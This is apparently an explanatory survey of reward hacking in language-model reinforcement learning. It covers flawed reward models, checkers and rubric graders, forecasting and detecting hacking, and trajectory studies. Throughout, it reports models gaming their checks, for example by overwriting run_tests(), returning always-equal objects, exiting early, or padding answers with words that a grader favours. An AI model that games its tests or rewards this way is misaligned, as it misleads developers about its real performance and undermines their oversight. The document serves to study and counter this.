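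Suppose the best answer has a reward of 1 and a probability of 0.001, a mediocre one has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 0.2, and all others have a reward of −1. The average reward is about −0.64, and training pushes up the mediocre answer about 175 times as strongly as the best one. The policy soon produces the mediocre answer almost every time, and training stalls because its answers now score alike.

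If a faulty reward model gives the mediocre answer −1 as well, only the best answer scores above average, and the policy moves straight towards it. Shang and colleagues prove that the time saved can be arbitrarily large if the best answer is rare enough at the start. The proof again uses a simplified policy that treats answers as unrelated. If the mediocre answer resembles the best one, moving towards the mediocre one may do no harm.

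Standard accuracy weights every wrongly ordered pair equally. Shang and colleagues propose a version that does not count a mistake if the rejected answer still scores below the policy's average score, because training is then unlikely to make that answer more common.

### Do newer benchmarks predict training results?

They tested both versions with 13 reward models and four small policies from the Llama, OLMo and Qwen families. The forgiving version usually predicted the gain in true reward better, but neither version reached a rank correlation of 0.4, and some correlations were negative. Accuracy on *RewardBench 2* predicted the gain much less well than accuracy on the training prompts did.

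Malik and colleagues had already found a similar limit in their own benchmark. They used 17 reward models to train Tulu 3 8B with PPO. The weakest produced worse policies, but those scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 on the benchmark produced about equally good ones if they suited the training set-up. When a reward model came from a different base model than the policy, or had learned from different prompts, results dropped sharply, even for some of the top scorers. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to apply a high-scoring reward model's recipe to their own base model rather than download the finished reward model. They reported the best checkpoint from each run, so their results don't show which reward models would have continued to work well under longer training.

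A reward model's size may affect training in ways that its accuracy doesn't measure. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports that with a 7B reward model, the policy's scores tended to rise because its answers got longer, while answer lengths stayed much more stable with a 72B one. A higher *RewardBench* score did not necessarily lead to a better policy.

*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared two judges that write out their reasoning before choosing an answer. The judges, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, scored within 0.6 points of each other on three benchmarks. Each was then used to train Qwen3-8B, and the reward rose steadily in both runs. Qwen3-8B kept improving with Qwen3-14B as the judge, but its performance collapsed with RRM-32B.

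The judges differed in how often they were right for the wrong reason, such as preferring a sympathetic reply because it used bullet points. On one benchmark, 59% of RRM-32B's correct verdicts were reached for the wrong reason, compared with 40% of Qwen3-14B's. Lai and colleagues then scored judges on whether both the verdict and the reasoning were right. This score correlated with the quality of the trained policies at 0.92 to 0.96, compared with 0.22 to 0.38 for ordinary accuracy.

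Those correlations would probably be weaker in other settings. They come from a handful of judges, some of which the researchers had trained to do well on this score, and Gemini 3 Pro both wrote the reference reasoning and graded the judges against it. One result also goes against the correlation. Training Qwen3-14B on verdicts alone lowered its combined score on one benchmark from 44.5% to 40.1%, but the policy trained with it then averaged 59.4, slightly above the 59.1 of the policy trained with the original Qwen3-14B.

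*Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests reward models on individual users' preferences, also reports that its scores correlate more strongly with the quality of trained policies than other benchmarks' scores do. No one has yet compared its scores with the reasoning score on the same policies.

Developers could instead train a policy briefly with each candidate reward model and compare the policies on a withheld measure. This would test how well each reward model suits the policy, but it would favour reward models that produce quick early gains. In the Pythia experiments, the proxies that led early were the ones that later levelled off.

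## What happens when the proxy is an automatic checker?

A reward model imitates people's judgements, while an automatic checker applies written criteria, such as a known solution or a set of tests. For tasks with no single correct result, such as medical advice, developers can write a list of weighted criteria, called a rubric, and have a language model decide which ones an answer meets. The reward is the weighted share of criteria met.

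Unlike reward models, tests and answer checkers stay as reliable when the policy's answers change. A check that 7 × 8 equals 56 works equally well at every stage of training. But tests can still miss errors, a rubric can leave out requirements, and the model that applies the rubric can misjudge whether an answer meets the requirements that are included.

In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) gave models puzzles that required working out a rule, such as "trains carrying red cars go east". Models trained with automatic checkers, including GPT-5 and Olmo 3, instead listed the right label for each train. The checker accepted these lists because it compared only the outputs. GPT-4o and Ministral, which were not trained this way, did not list labels, but they differ from the other models in many other ways too.

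### What ideal training would do with a checker's errors

*Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) starts from the exact solution of the RLHF objective, in which two answers with the same reward keep their initial probability ratio.

Suppose 30% of a model's answers are right, 10% are wrong but pass the checker, and 60% are rejected. With a very weak KL penalty, ideal training removes the rejected answers, raising the proxy reward from 40% to 100% and true success from 30% to 75%. The gap between them grows from 10 to 25 points, even though a quarter of the accepted answers are wrong both before and after training.

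On this account, training with an imperfect checker still improves the model and only passes on errors the model already made. Real training takes small steps with parameters that all prompts share, and its results can be better or worse than in this ideal case.

### Countdown-Code

To see such departures, researchers need a task whose true result is easy to compute. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) uses an arithmetic game in which a model must combine numbers such as 6, 83, 96 and 10 to reach a target such as 57. The model returns both its solution and the test that checks it, so it can pass the test without solving the puzzle.

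The proxy reward is 1 if the test passes. The true reward is 1 if the model's expression reaches the original target and uses each number exactly once. The researchers trained models with GRPO on the proxy reward and a small reward for correct formatting. They recorded the true reward but did not use it in training. They counted an answer as a hack if it earned the proxy reward but not the true reward.

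Of eight off-the-shelf models, only Qwen2.5-3B Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B learned to hack. The other six got better at the puzzles, although they could have used the same loophole.

The results changed when the researchers fine-tuned the models on solutions by OpenAI's o4-mini before reinforcement learning. They had kept only the solutions that passed the test, which is common practice, but o4-mini had occasionally hacked the test when it couldn't find an answer. About 190 of the 15,599 remaining examples (1.2%) were hacks. Some models that had not learned to hack before now did so within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and the hacking rates for Qwen2.5-7B Instruct and Qwen3-8B peaked at 80% to 90%. The rate stayed near zero for Llama 3.1 8B and below 20% for Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3-4B.

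The true reward stopped rising when hacking began in the two models that hacked without fine-tuning, and it fell in Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B. In the final evaluation, 96.3% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers were hacks when it always chose the most likely token. When the researchers removed the hacks from the fine-tuning data and repeated the training, hacking stayed near zero and the true reward reached about 0.78.

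A further test suggests that the share of hacks in the data matters more than their number. Llama 3.2 3B eventually hacked about 80% of the time with 100 hacks among 2,000 examples, but stayed below 20% with nearly twice as many hacks among 15,599 examples. The smaller dataset also contained far fewer honest solutions, which may partly explain the difference.

Tracking only the hacking rate can also make a failed run look successful. Strict instructions not to tamper with the test kept hacking below 20%, but the true reward fell to zero. Penalising detected hacks during training also kept hacking below 20%, and the true reward recovered and kept rising.

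### Planted biases in a rubric grader

With rubrics, nobody can compute the true reward exactly. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, dealt with this by planting a known flaw. In their environment, CHERRL, the training reward is

$$r_{\text{proxy}}=r_{\text{clean}}+\alpha\,b,$$

where $r_{\text{clean}}$ is a judge model's ordinary rubric score, $b$ is 1 if the answer has a chosen irrelevant feature and 0 otherwise, and $\alpha$ is 0.5. The features were particular words, a particular format, blessing phrases and praise of the answer itself.

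The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with each bonus on two datasets, VerInstruct for instruction-following and HealthBench for medical questions. They counted hacking as starting at the step where the two rewards had clearly separated and the feature had become common among high-scoring answers. The table also gives scores on a related benchmark after training. Before training, Qwen3-4B scored 31.7 for instruction-following and 42.8 for health.

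| Bonus for | VerInstruct: hacking starts | Instruction score | HealthBench: hacking starts | Health score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 33.3 | – | 47.4 |
| Particular words | Step 116 | 27.3 | Step 91 | 44.4 |
| Self-praise | Step 478 | 23.7 | Step 460 | 36.1 |
| Format | Step 301 | 27.3 | No hacking | – |
| Blessing phrases | No hacking | – | Step 68 | 43.2 |

Hacking appeared in six of the eight settings, with the proxy reward rising while the clean reward levelled off or fell. On instruction-following, all three hacked models ended up worse than before training. On health questions, the bonus for particular words removed about two-thirds of the improvement that unbiased training produced, and the bonus for self-praise left the model well below its starting score.

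The steps at which hacking starts are approximate. In the VerInstruct format run, the estimate ranges from step 301 to step 443, depending on how strict the threshold is. The clean score is the judge's score without the planted bonus, so it may still contain other biases.

No hacking appeared for blessing phrases on VerInstruct or for the format on HealthBench. Wang and colleagues suggest that these features are rare in those kinds of answer, so the model might need many more training steps to find the bonus. This is plausible because, under GRPO, a bonus has no effect unless at least one answer in the group earns it. If one answer in a thousand has the feature, fewer than 1% of groups of eight will contain it. Inability is a less likely explanation for the format, since Qwen3-4B produced it in 66% of trials when asked.

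The researchers did not extend the two runs to test their explanation. Countdown-Code offers some support for it, since a few hacks in the fine-tuning data were enough for reinforcement learning to amplify them.

### Tool calls that improve only in part

A checker can also misdirect training when the model uses no recognisable trick. In *SLCA-GRPO*, Zhan, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained models to call software tools, such as an order-tracking service, and then summarise the results for a user. For comparison, they also trained models with an existing method, ToolPO. One part of ToolPO's reward came from a judge model that decided whether the request had been solved, and another compared the tool calls with reference calls.

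In the run with Qwen2.5-3B, the judge's reward rose from 0.24 to 0.50. A process score, which gives partial credit for tool names, arguments, formatting and the number of initial calls, rose from 0.75 to 0.84. Strict success, the share of requests with a process score of at least 0.9, fell from 65% to 51%.

An average score can rise while strict success falls. Suppose 65 of 100 requests score 0.95 and the other 35 score 0.38, giving an average of 0.75. If 51 later score 0.95 and the other 49 score 0.73, the average rises to 0.84. The model now makes fewer serious mistakes but also gets fewer requests completely right, which matters if a single wrong argument cancels the wrong order.

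The larger models failed in other ways:

| Model | Strict success at the end | Change in tool calls |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 51% | Calls remained well formed |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20% | Valid calls per request fell from 1.91 to 0.73, as the model left many unfinished |
| Qwen3-8B | About 32% | Calls per request rose from 1.71 to 3.98, when about two were needed |

Part of the reward applied to both the tool calls and the summary, so a good summary could reinforce the poor tool calls that preceded it. None of this looks like a strategy for fooling the judge. When Zhan and colleagues replaced the judge's verdict with a fixed rule based on the reference calls, the 7B model's strict success rose from 20% to 77%. Strict success favours the rule because both rely on the same reference calls. But accuracy on a separate tool-calling benchmark also rose, from 25% to 69%, so the judge's verdict was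 probably a major cause of the collapse.

The evidence for the 3B model is weaker. The curves come from single runs, although the final strict success averaged 51% over three runs. Strict success is determined by applying a threshold to the process score, which may be too low for valid calls that differ from the reference. Some of the fall could therefore reflect different solutions rather than worse ones.

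### Do planted flaws exaggerate the problem?

Countdown-Code lets a model change its own test, and CHERRL gives a large bonus for a single feature. Ordinary checkers may offer fewer opportunities to hack, so these experiments could exaggerate how often hacking occurs. However, o4-mini produced the hacks in Countdown-Code's fine-tuning data without being prompted to.

*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) provides the best evidence for the objection. It studies flaws in MBPP, a widely used set of programming tasks with about three tests each. A later project wrote about 105 more tests for each task. Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B on the same 250 tasks with either the original or the additional tests as the reward, and specified the main analyses in advance.

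The original tests inflated the reward by 8.37 percentage points. Of the 2,821 rewarded programs that failed the additional tests, about 48% had real bugs. Yet after 400 steps, the model trained on the additional tests was only 0.20 points better on new tasks, with a likely upper limit of 0.75 points. The share of wrongly rewarded programs was at its long-run level from the first steps, and untrained models produced the same wrong programs. Two other model families also showed no sizeable loss, but all the models had 1.5 billion parameters or fewer, and larger models or longer training could give a different result.

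Rubric graders with no planted flaw provide evidence against the objection. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on medical rubrics with GPT-4o mini as the grader and had a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, score the same answers. Both scores rose at first, but the score from the stronger model peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training grader's climbed to 72%. On science questions, the stronger model's score fell 22 points from its peak.

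*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) examined the criteria for which a model had just begun to earn credit. With GPT-4o mini as the grader, the share of these that three stronger models unanimously rejected rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With a more accurate grader, the share stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend.

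Li and colleagues offer a possible reason why natural flaws grow in some experiments and not in others. They trained a tiny network on 64 multiplication problems with a checker that accepted the right answer and one wrong answer for each problem. They kept the number of errors constant but varied how many problems shared the same wrong answer. Before training, wrong answers made up about 13% of accepted answers. After training, they made up 2.5% when every problem had its own wrong answer and 16% when all 64 shared one.

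The difference arises because the problems share parameters. Training on a problem where the checker accepts a given wrong answer makes that answer more likely on the other problems, and training on one where the checker rejects it makes it less likely. When each problem had its own parameters, the effect disappeared. The size of the training steps also matters. With steps three times larger, the share of wrong answers rose by 60 points when the checker accepted the same wrong answer on every problem. With the largest steps, even an error accepted on only one problem became more common.

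This fits the larger experiments, though none of them tested it. In Countdown-Code, a single way of satisfying the test works on every puzzle, whereas in Zhang's study a wrong program usually passes the tests for only one task. Rubrics often repeat general criteria such as "well-organized", so a model can use the same trick on many prompts. Planted flaws probably exaggerate the danger from scattered gaps in a test suite, but they better represent a weakness that recurs across tasks.

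### What the shapes of the curves imply

| Proxy and true measure | Example | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Apart from the start, with a steady gap | Zhang's programming tests | The model already made errors that the checker accepts |
| True measure levels off, then the curves part | The two off-the-shelf models that hacked in Countdown-Code | Honest progress stalled while a shortcut still paid |
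| True measure falls as the proxy rises | Qwen2.5-7B after contaminated fine-tuning | The shortcut replaced answers the model could get right |
| No parting | The other six off-the-shelf models, and two CHERRL settings | The model had not found a shortcut, or there was none within reach |

A stall in training can lead to hacking because GRPO scores each attempt relative to the others in its group. If a model makes eight attempts at a puzzle it can't solve and the only one that passes the checker is a hack, the hack gets an advantage of +2.65 and the seven honest failures get −0.38 each, so only the hack is reinforced.

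A shortcut can also displace honest work that often succeeds. Suppose two of the eight attempts are hacks, three are honest successes and three are honest failures. Each success, hacked or honest, gets +0.77 and each failure gets −1.29. The honest attempts average −0.26, so training makes honest work less common even though it succeeds half the time.

A widening gap is weaker evidence than a falling true measure, because ideal training can widen the gap without favouring wrong answers. The share of accepted answers that are wrong is more informative if researchers calculate it for each prompt and then average the results. Pooling all the answers gives some prompts more weight as training proceeds. In the multiplication experiment, this change in weighting alone would have raised the share by 5.7 points under ideal training.

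When the true measure is a score from another model acting as judge, the judge's bias could distort the curve. Yang and colleagues argue that a constant bias would shift the whole curve up or down but couldn't make it turn downwards. They acknowledge that the judge's errors might change as the policy changes.

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) proves that even a complete record of the training rewards is sometimes not enough to determine whether the answers are correct. This is a formal reason to also record a measure that is withheld from training.

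Even when the training grader's scores and stronger models' scores rise together, both may share a flaw. Mahmoud and colleagues found that the two rose together in the medical run with the more accurate grader. When the stronger models compared answers using the rubric, they preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts, but without the rubric they preferred the original model on 78.4%. About 90% of the rubric's weight rewarded answers for including something, and the trained model's answers had become more complete but also longer, less relevant and less accurate.

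## Can the split between proxy and purpose be predicted?

A withheld measure reveals a problem only after the model has started to get worse. Developers would rather be warned while they can still change the reward, or before they pay for the run. Researchers tried to provide such a warning in several studies from 2026.

### Abilities that appear before hacking

Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, trained Qwen2.5-Coder-14B Instruct with GRPO on programming-contest problems. The reward was the share of tests a program passed in an incomplete test suite. A program could also pass by cheating, either by returning an object that compares as equal to any expected answer, exiting before a test could fail, or adding a settings file that changes how the tests run. A complete test suite served as the withheld measure.

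The pass rate on the incomplete suite rose to 0.86. The pass rate on the complete suite peaked at 0.49 near step 100, then fell to 0.12. The researchers counted a program as a hack if it scored at least 0.8 on the incomplete suite and less than 0.1 on the complete one. Sustained hacking began around step 164, when the hacking rate reached 25% and stayed there at the next evaluation. The rate later approached 65%.

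To find out what the model had learned by then, the researchers built a diagnostic set of problems paired with finished programs, some honest, some hacks and some ordinary failures. At each checkpoint they asked the model whether a program solved the problem, whether a limited checker would accept it, and how the program might pass the checker without solving the problem. Two judge models scored the replies from 0 to 5. The researchers used the same programs throughout, so any change in the scores came from changes in the model rather than from differences in the programs it wrote at each checkpoint.

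| Measure | Step at which it passed 0.25 |
|---|---|
| Judging whether a program is correct | About 27 |
| Predicting what the checker accepts | About 47 |
| Explaining how a wrong program could pass | About 103 |
| Sustained hacking | About 164 |

The name of the earliest ability is a little misleading, because the scoring rules reward a clear, justified verdict on the program even if the verdict is wrong. At step 40, the model's reasoning treated 82% of the hacks in the diagnostic set as correct solutions. By step 200, that share had fallen to 14%, and its reasoning identified 74% of the hacks as wrong. The ability that appeared near step 27 was probably a readiness to give verdicts, and accurate verdicts on hacks came much later.

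The questions also contain two hints, a mention of a limited checker and a request for a way around it. About a third of the exploits the model could explain when asked were missing from its written reasoning during training. Some of that gap may exist only because the hints pointed the model towards the answer.

### Forecasting from a checkpoint

Beigi and colleagues combined the three abilities into one score, the share of hacks in the diagnostic set for which all three replies scored at least 4. They then took 200 checkpoints from before sustained hacking and looked at the hacking rate 20 steps later:

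| Current hacking rate | Low combined score | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 5% | 5% | 18% | 37% |
| 5% to 15% | 12% | 31% | 56% |
| 15% to 30% | 25% | 48% | 63% |

A checkpoint that hardly ever hacked but had a high score later hacked more than one that had a low score and was already hacking 15% to 30% of the time. The current hacking rate therefore does not fully predict later hacking.

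The table compares checkpoints with similar hacking rates but does not match them by training step. Both the score and the hacking rate rise over a run, so a high-scoring checkpoint is probably also a later one, and the step count alone might forecast nearly as well as the score.

The reported 40-step lead is also less useful than it sounds. The combined score passed 0.35 near step 124, well before sustained hacking began, but the pass rate on the complete suite had already peaked by then. Developers who can run the complete tests at every checkpoint might get a warning just as early from those tests. The diagnostic set is more useful when the true measure is expensive, as expert review is, because experts would need to label the programs only once.

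The same score can also correspond to different rates of hacking in different models. In a comparison of several models, Llama 3 8B Instruct finished with the highest combined score, 0.82, but hacked only 48% of the time. The 14B Qwen model scored 0.78 and hacked 65% of the time.

### Changing the reward and the activations

At step 180, when the model was hacking about 40% of the time, Beigi and colleagues copied it and continued training the copies with different rewards. In three of the copies, they blocked two of the three ways to cheat. Sixty steps later, those three copies were using the remaining method in 49% to 61% of their answers. Their ability to explain that method had risen 12 to 17 steps before their use of it did.

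Another copy trained on the complete test suite. Its hacking rate fell to 6% within 20 steps and then to 3%, but its combined score stayed near 0.73. When the researchers restored the flawed reward after 80 steps, sustained hacking returned in 22 steps, compared with 164 in the original run. With random rewards, by contrast, the combined score fell back to about 0.15.

The researchers take the quick return of hacking as a sign that the ability had survived. A simpler explanation, compatible with theirs, is that GRPO has hacks to reinforce almost at once, because a model that still hacks 3% of the time will produce at least one hack in about 22% of groups of eight answers. Either way, a low hacking rate after the reward has been repaired is poor evidence that the model has forgotten how to hack.

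The team also changed the model's internal activations. For each ability, they averaged the activations before high-scoring replies and subtracted the average before low-scoring ones, which gave a direction $v$. They then removed the part of an activation $h$ that lies along it:

$$h'=h-\alpha\,\frac{v\cdot h}{\|v\|^2}\,v$$

If $h=(3,1)$, $v=(1,1)$ and $\alpha=1$, the result is $(1,-1)$, which has no component along $v$. Removing all three directions lowered the hacking rate by 26 percentage points. Coding accuracy on questions without a checker barely changed, from 0.61 to 0.59.

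This shows that the directions contribute to hacking in a model that already hacks, but not that they started it, because the researchers derived them from step 200. The change also had side effects, as fewer partly correct programs passed the incomplete suite and ordinary failures became more common. *Breaking Bad* (2026) instead studies an internal signal that a task is going badly, extracted without examples of hacking.

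### Predicting onset before the run

In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) try to forecast hacking from the training recipe alone, meaning the starting model, the problems and their order, and settings such as the learning rate. They define onset as the first step at which at least half of the sampled answers are hacks. If a run never reaches that threshold, they use its last step as the onset.

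Most of the runs use LeetCode programming problems. The prompt states that run_tests() will evaluate the solution but doesn't include its code, so a model can write its own run_tests() that accepts any solution and receive the reward for passing.

SimHack doesn't simulate the network. For each problem, it stores the probabilities of a correct answer, a hack and anything else. At every simulated step it draws answers at random from these probabilities, computes how strongly GRPO would reinforce them, and updates the probabilities. Let $u_t$ be the change in a behaviour's log-odds, relative to "anything else", since training began. Apart from some smoothing, the update is

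$$u_{t+1}=(1+\eta_t A_t)\,u_t+\eta_t b_t,\qquad p_t\propto p_0\,e^{u_t}.$$

Here $\eta_t$ follows the learning rate, $A_t$ amplifies or dampens the change so far, and $b_t$ adds a new change. $A_t$ and $b_t$ both depend on the answers just drawn for all the problems in the batch, so a rewarded hack on one problem can make hacking more likely on another. The researchers estimate the strength of these effects from recorded runs.

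Suppose a model answers a problem correctly 30% of the time and hacks 5% of the time. To keep the arithmetic simple, let $\eta=1$ and hold the effects constant. Correct answers have $A=0$ and $b=0.2$, and hacks have $A=0.5$ and $b=0.8$.

| Step | $u$, correct | $u$, hack | Correct | Hack | Anything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 30% | 5% | 65% |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 32% | 10% | 58% |
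| 2 | 0.4 | 2.0 | 31% | 25% | 44% |
| 3 | 0.6 | 3.8 | 16% | 65% | 19% |

The split begins at step 3. Training reinforces correct answers at every step, but they become slightly more common and then much rarer because hacks increase faster and displace them.

In the real simulator, the effects vary with the random draws, so one recipe produces a range of onset times. If 5% of answers are hacks, the chance that a batch of answers to this problem contains none is 44% with 16 answers and about 4% with 64. This fits the finding that onset tended to come earlier with more sampled answers per problem.

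The researchers recorded 325 training runs under 33 recipes. For the main test, they fitted SimHack to ten runs of Qwen3-0.6B and used it to predict the onset for Qwen3-4B under eight other recipes. They also ran each of those eight recipes ten times. The predicted median onset was off by 11.3% on average, and the predicted order of the recipes had a rank correlation of 0.85 with the real order. Estimates from five real runs of the same recipe were less accurate, with an error of 23.5% and a correlation of 0.67.

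One recipe had zero error under both methods, probably because hacking rarely reached half of the answers before training ended. Excluding that recipe, the errors are 12.9% and 26.9%. SimHack was also only slightly better than five real runs at predicting the 20th percentile of onset, which is the more useful figure for a cautious developer.

The ten small runs took about 133 GPU-hours, compared with 49 for a single run of the larger model, so the method saves computing time only when a developer compares three or more recipes.

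Deng and colleagues then used the simulator to choose among different orders for the same problems. Four hand-designed orders looked promising, and in real training, onset came 96.6% later on average with these than with four standard orders. Before onset, the models also gave honest correct answers 4.7% more often in relative terms. The delay helps if training stops before onset, but it doesn't remove the loophole.

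### Does the initial hacking rate matter?

SimHack's developers found that a model that hacks more often before training can still take longer to reach onset. They contrast this with Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), an earlier blog post that found the initial rate informative. Its experiments gave Llama 3.2 1B Instruct a hidden bonus for using a particular word in stories about an ancient forest:

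| Rewarded word | Initial frequency | Steps until half the stories used it |
|---|---|---|
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | More than 100 |

Rarer words took longer to become common in the stories, but rarity did not prevent it for any word. "Tuesday" appeared in 47.7% of stories by step 100, and its share was still rising.

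The two findings conflict less than they appear to, because the forest experiment changed only the word, whereas Deng and colleagues compared different models and recipes. Prime Intellect also reports that when the hidden word stayed the same and the difficulty of the visible task changed, the word took over after anywhere from 38 to 77 steps. Initial frequency is therefore informative when everything else is equal, which is rarely true of two real training plans.

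How often the checker accepts the hack also matters. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model against AI judges that sometimes accept worthless answers, such as a lone bracket or the words "Thought process:". Before training, they multiplied how often the model produced each pattern by how often the judge accepted it. With 256 answers per step, a pattern that makes up 4% of answers and that the judge accepts 20% of the time earns about 2.0 rewards per step. A pattern that makes up 1.2% of answers but that the judge accepts 90% of the time earns about 2.8, so the model should exploit the rarer pattern first.

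The product of acceptance rate and frequency identified the pattern the model exploited first in all 12 main runs where it exploited one. Acceptance rate alone identified it in six of those runs, and frequency alone in two. Doubling the product roughly halved the time before exploitation began. This fits the earlier explanation for the CHERRL runs without hacking.

The prediction covers only the first exploit. Once that exploit has spread, a pattern that the judge accepts even more often can replace it, as happened in several runs.

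### Easier problems and their order

Lyu and colleagues also trained on hard and easy problems separately. In 7 of 12 matched pairs, the model exploited the judge only on the hard problems, and the reverse never occurred. A likely reason is that GRPO reinforces a hack most strongly when the honest attempts in its group fail, which happens more often on hard problems. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) likewise reports that hacking usually increased with difficulty in a test of five finished models on puzzle games.

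Easier problems could only delay hacking, though. In November 2026, Wong, Engels and Nanda tested this in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, using Qwen3-4B and a test-overwriting loophole like SimHack's. The model initially solved problems in their hard dataset 20% of the time. Their easy dataset was the same size but included simpler problems, which raised the initial success rate to 49%.

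Without monitoring, all ten runs on the hard data ended in hacking, compared with six of ten on the easy data. Across all settings, hacking also began about 70 steps later on the easy data. When the researchers extended the easy runs from 400 to 800 steps, neither the hacking rates nor the performance changed much, which is good evidence that the runs that hadn't hacked were not just slower to start. The evidence that hacking is more common on the hard data is weaker, because a gap at least this large in the same direction would arise by chance about 4% of the time.

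Postponing hard problems is different from replacing them. Under SimHack's easy-first order, hacking began earlier than under many other orders. Deng and colleagues suggest that this order concentrates the hard problems late in training, when few honest solutions compete with the hacks. Developers often order problems from easy to hard because it helps learning, so this result is worth testing in other environments.

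Prime Intellect found that very easy tasks can also encourage hacking. The bonus word took over in 47 steps when only the easiest requirement applied, and in 77 when seven requirements did. The reward probably explains why the word experiments differ from the coding experiments. A model that already does the word task perfectly can still gain by adding the bonus word, whereas a correct program already earns the full reward, so a hack adds nothing. Easier data should therefore help most when a correct answer can earn as much as a hack.

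### Detection without a withheld measure

The methods so far need someone to recognise a hack, either in a diagnostic set or in recorded runs. In *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints*, Wang, Pham and colleagues (2026) sort answers into groups before anyone decides which group contains the hacks.

For each answer, the method computes the gradient that would make the answer more likely. It does this only for small adapters in the five layers that change the text's internal representation most, then compresses the gradient into a short vector, the fingerprint. An algorithm divides the fingerprints into two clusters. An expert, which in the experiments was a strong language model, reads the 16 answers closest to the centre of each cluster and labels the cluster as hacking or honest. Every other answer gets a score based on its distances to the two centres.

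In one test, the prompts for mathematics problems contained the right answer disguised as a problem number. The model could copy it and write plausible reasoning to support it. To check whether the model had done this, the researchers replaced the number with a wrong one. If the model's answer was then wrong, they counted its original answer as a hack.

A detector's F1 score is high only if it finds most of the hacks and raises few false alarms. On programming and logic tasks, fingerprints had an F1 score of around 80%. The method from *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025), which measures how early in its reasoning a model can earn the reward, scored around 60%. A language model that read the reasoning scored about 40% on logic and 10% on programming. On mathematics, fingerprints worked from the earliest checkpoints, before hacking became dominant around step 20. Fingerprints became less accurate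 once more than 90% of the answers were hacks, because the clustering algorithm tends to produce clusters of similar size.

The researchers also used the scores to filter answers for further fine-tuning, starting from a checkpoint that was only partly hacking:

| Model | True accuracy, mathematics | True accuracy, programming |
|---|---|---|
| Starting checkpoint | 30.5% | 19.6% |
| Fine-tuned on random correct answers | 32.0% | 15.9% |
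| Fine-tuned on answers filtered by fingerprint | 37.1% | 23.3% |
| Trained without the loophole | 48.4% | 36.5% |

Filtering recovered part of the lost ability, but fixing the prompts would have been far better.

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* describes a limit on what training records alone can reveal, even if they include gradients. The limit doesn't apply to the fingerprint method because the 32 inspected answers add outside judgement. Even a modest amount of such judgement can greatly improve results. In an experiment from the same paper, a model had to rewrite a string of digits, but the checker looked only at the last two. Ordinary training ended with 99.4% of answers accepted and 2.2% correct. When the researchers checked a quarter of the accepted answers and used the results to correct the training, 95.2% were correct.

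### Larger models and unknown loopholes

Some of these results probably carry over to larger models. SimHack's predictions held when model size increased from 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. Mahmoud and colleagues repeated their medical rubric experiment with Qwen2.5 models of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and the share of wrongly credited criteria rose by about 25 percentage points in all three.

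A small model can also be too weak to reveal the problem. In Beigi and colleagues' experiments, the 1.5-billion-parameter model hacked only 8% of the time by the end of training, compared with 48% for the 7-billion-parameter model. Anyone who had used the smallest model for a trial run would have concluded that the test suite was fairly safe. SimHack avoided this because its smaller model could already exploit the loophole.

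It is less clear how well the methods would work on loopholes that nobody has listed. Beigi and colleagues knew all three ways to cheat, and SimHack needs a detector to label the hacks in its reference runs. Lyu and colleagues had to plant their patterns in the fine-tuning data. Before they did, only 19 of 174,760 answers contained any of the 14 patterns, and runs without planted patterns showed no exploitation within 300 steps. In Khalifa and colleagues' work, contaminated examples introduced patterns into the fine-tuning data by accident.

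Real loopholes can be stranger than any on such a list. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) reports that several versions of ChatGPT mentioned goblins and gremlins unusually often. OpenAI traced this to a reward model for a "nerdy" personality, which scored answers higher if they mentioned such creatures. SimHack could not have predicted this unless someone had already thought to count those mentions. Fingerprints might have done better because they need no list, but only if the goblin answers had formed their own cluster and a reader had recognised what was wrong with them.

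## What can a training trajectory establish, and when does it mislead?

Saved checkpoints can show when a behaviour appeared, how quickly it spread and what else changed at the same time, but they can't show on their own why it appeared. They also reveal nothing about behaviour that nobody measured. For example, plotting only the reward would not have revealed the goblins in ChatGPT's output, however often checkpoints were saved.

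*Latent State Models of Training Dynamics* (2023) is a useful precedent, although it did not concern preference training. Michael Hu and colleagues trained the same networks many times from different random seeds and recorded simple statistics of the weights, such as their mean and variance. They then fitted a hidden Markov model, which assumes that a process moves between a few unobserved states and that each state produces typical measurements. The fitted model divided every run into phases that nobody had to define in advance. Runs that passed through "detour" states, which other runs skipped, learned more slowly. The researchers could not have identified these detours from a single run, because a state is recognisable as a detour only when other runs skip it.

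In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Angelica Chen and colleagues studied models that fill in missing words. During a short period of training, the loss fell steeply and some attention heads, the components that determine which other words a model draws on, began to follow grammatical relations. Soon afterwards, the models became better at grammar. To test whether the attention pattern mattered, the researchers suppressed it by adding a term to the loss, and the models did worse on grammar. But when they suppressed the pattern only briefly, the final model was better than one trained without suppression. Observing ordinary training runs would not have shown that the pattern has a drawback as well as a benefit.

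### Designing a trajectory study

The choice of withheld measure matters most because it determines what the study can find. Most of the remaining work is making the checkpoints comparable.

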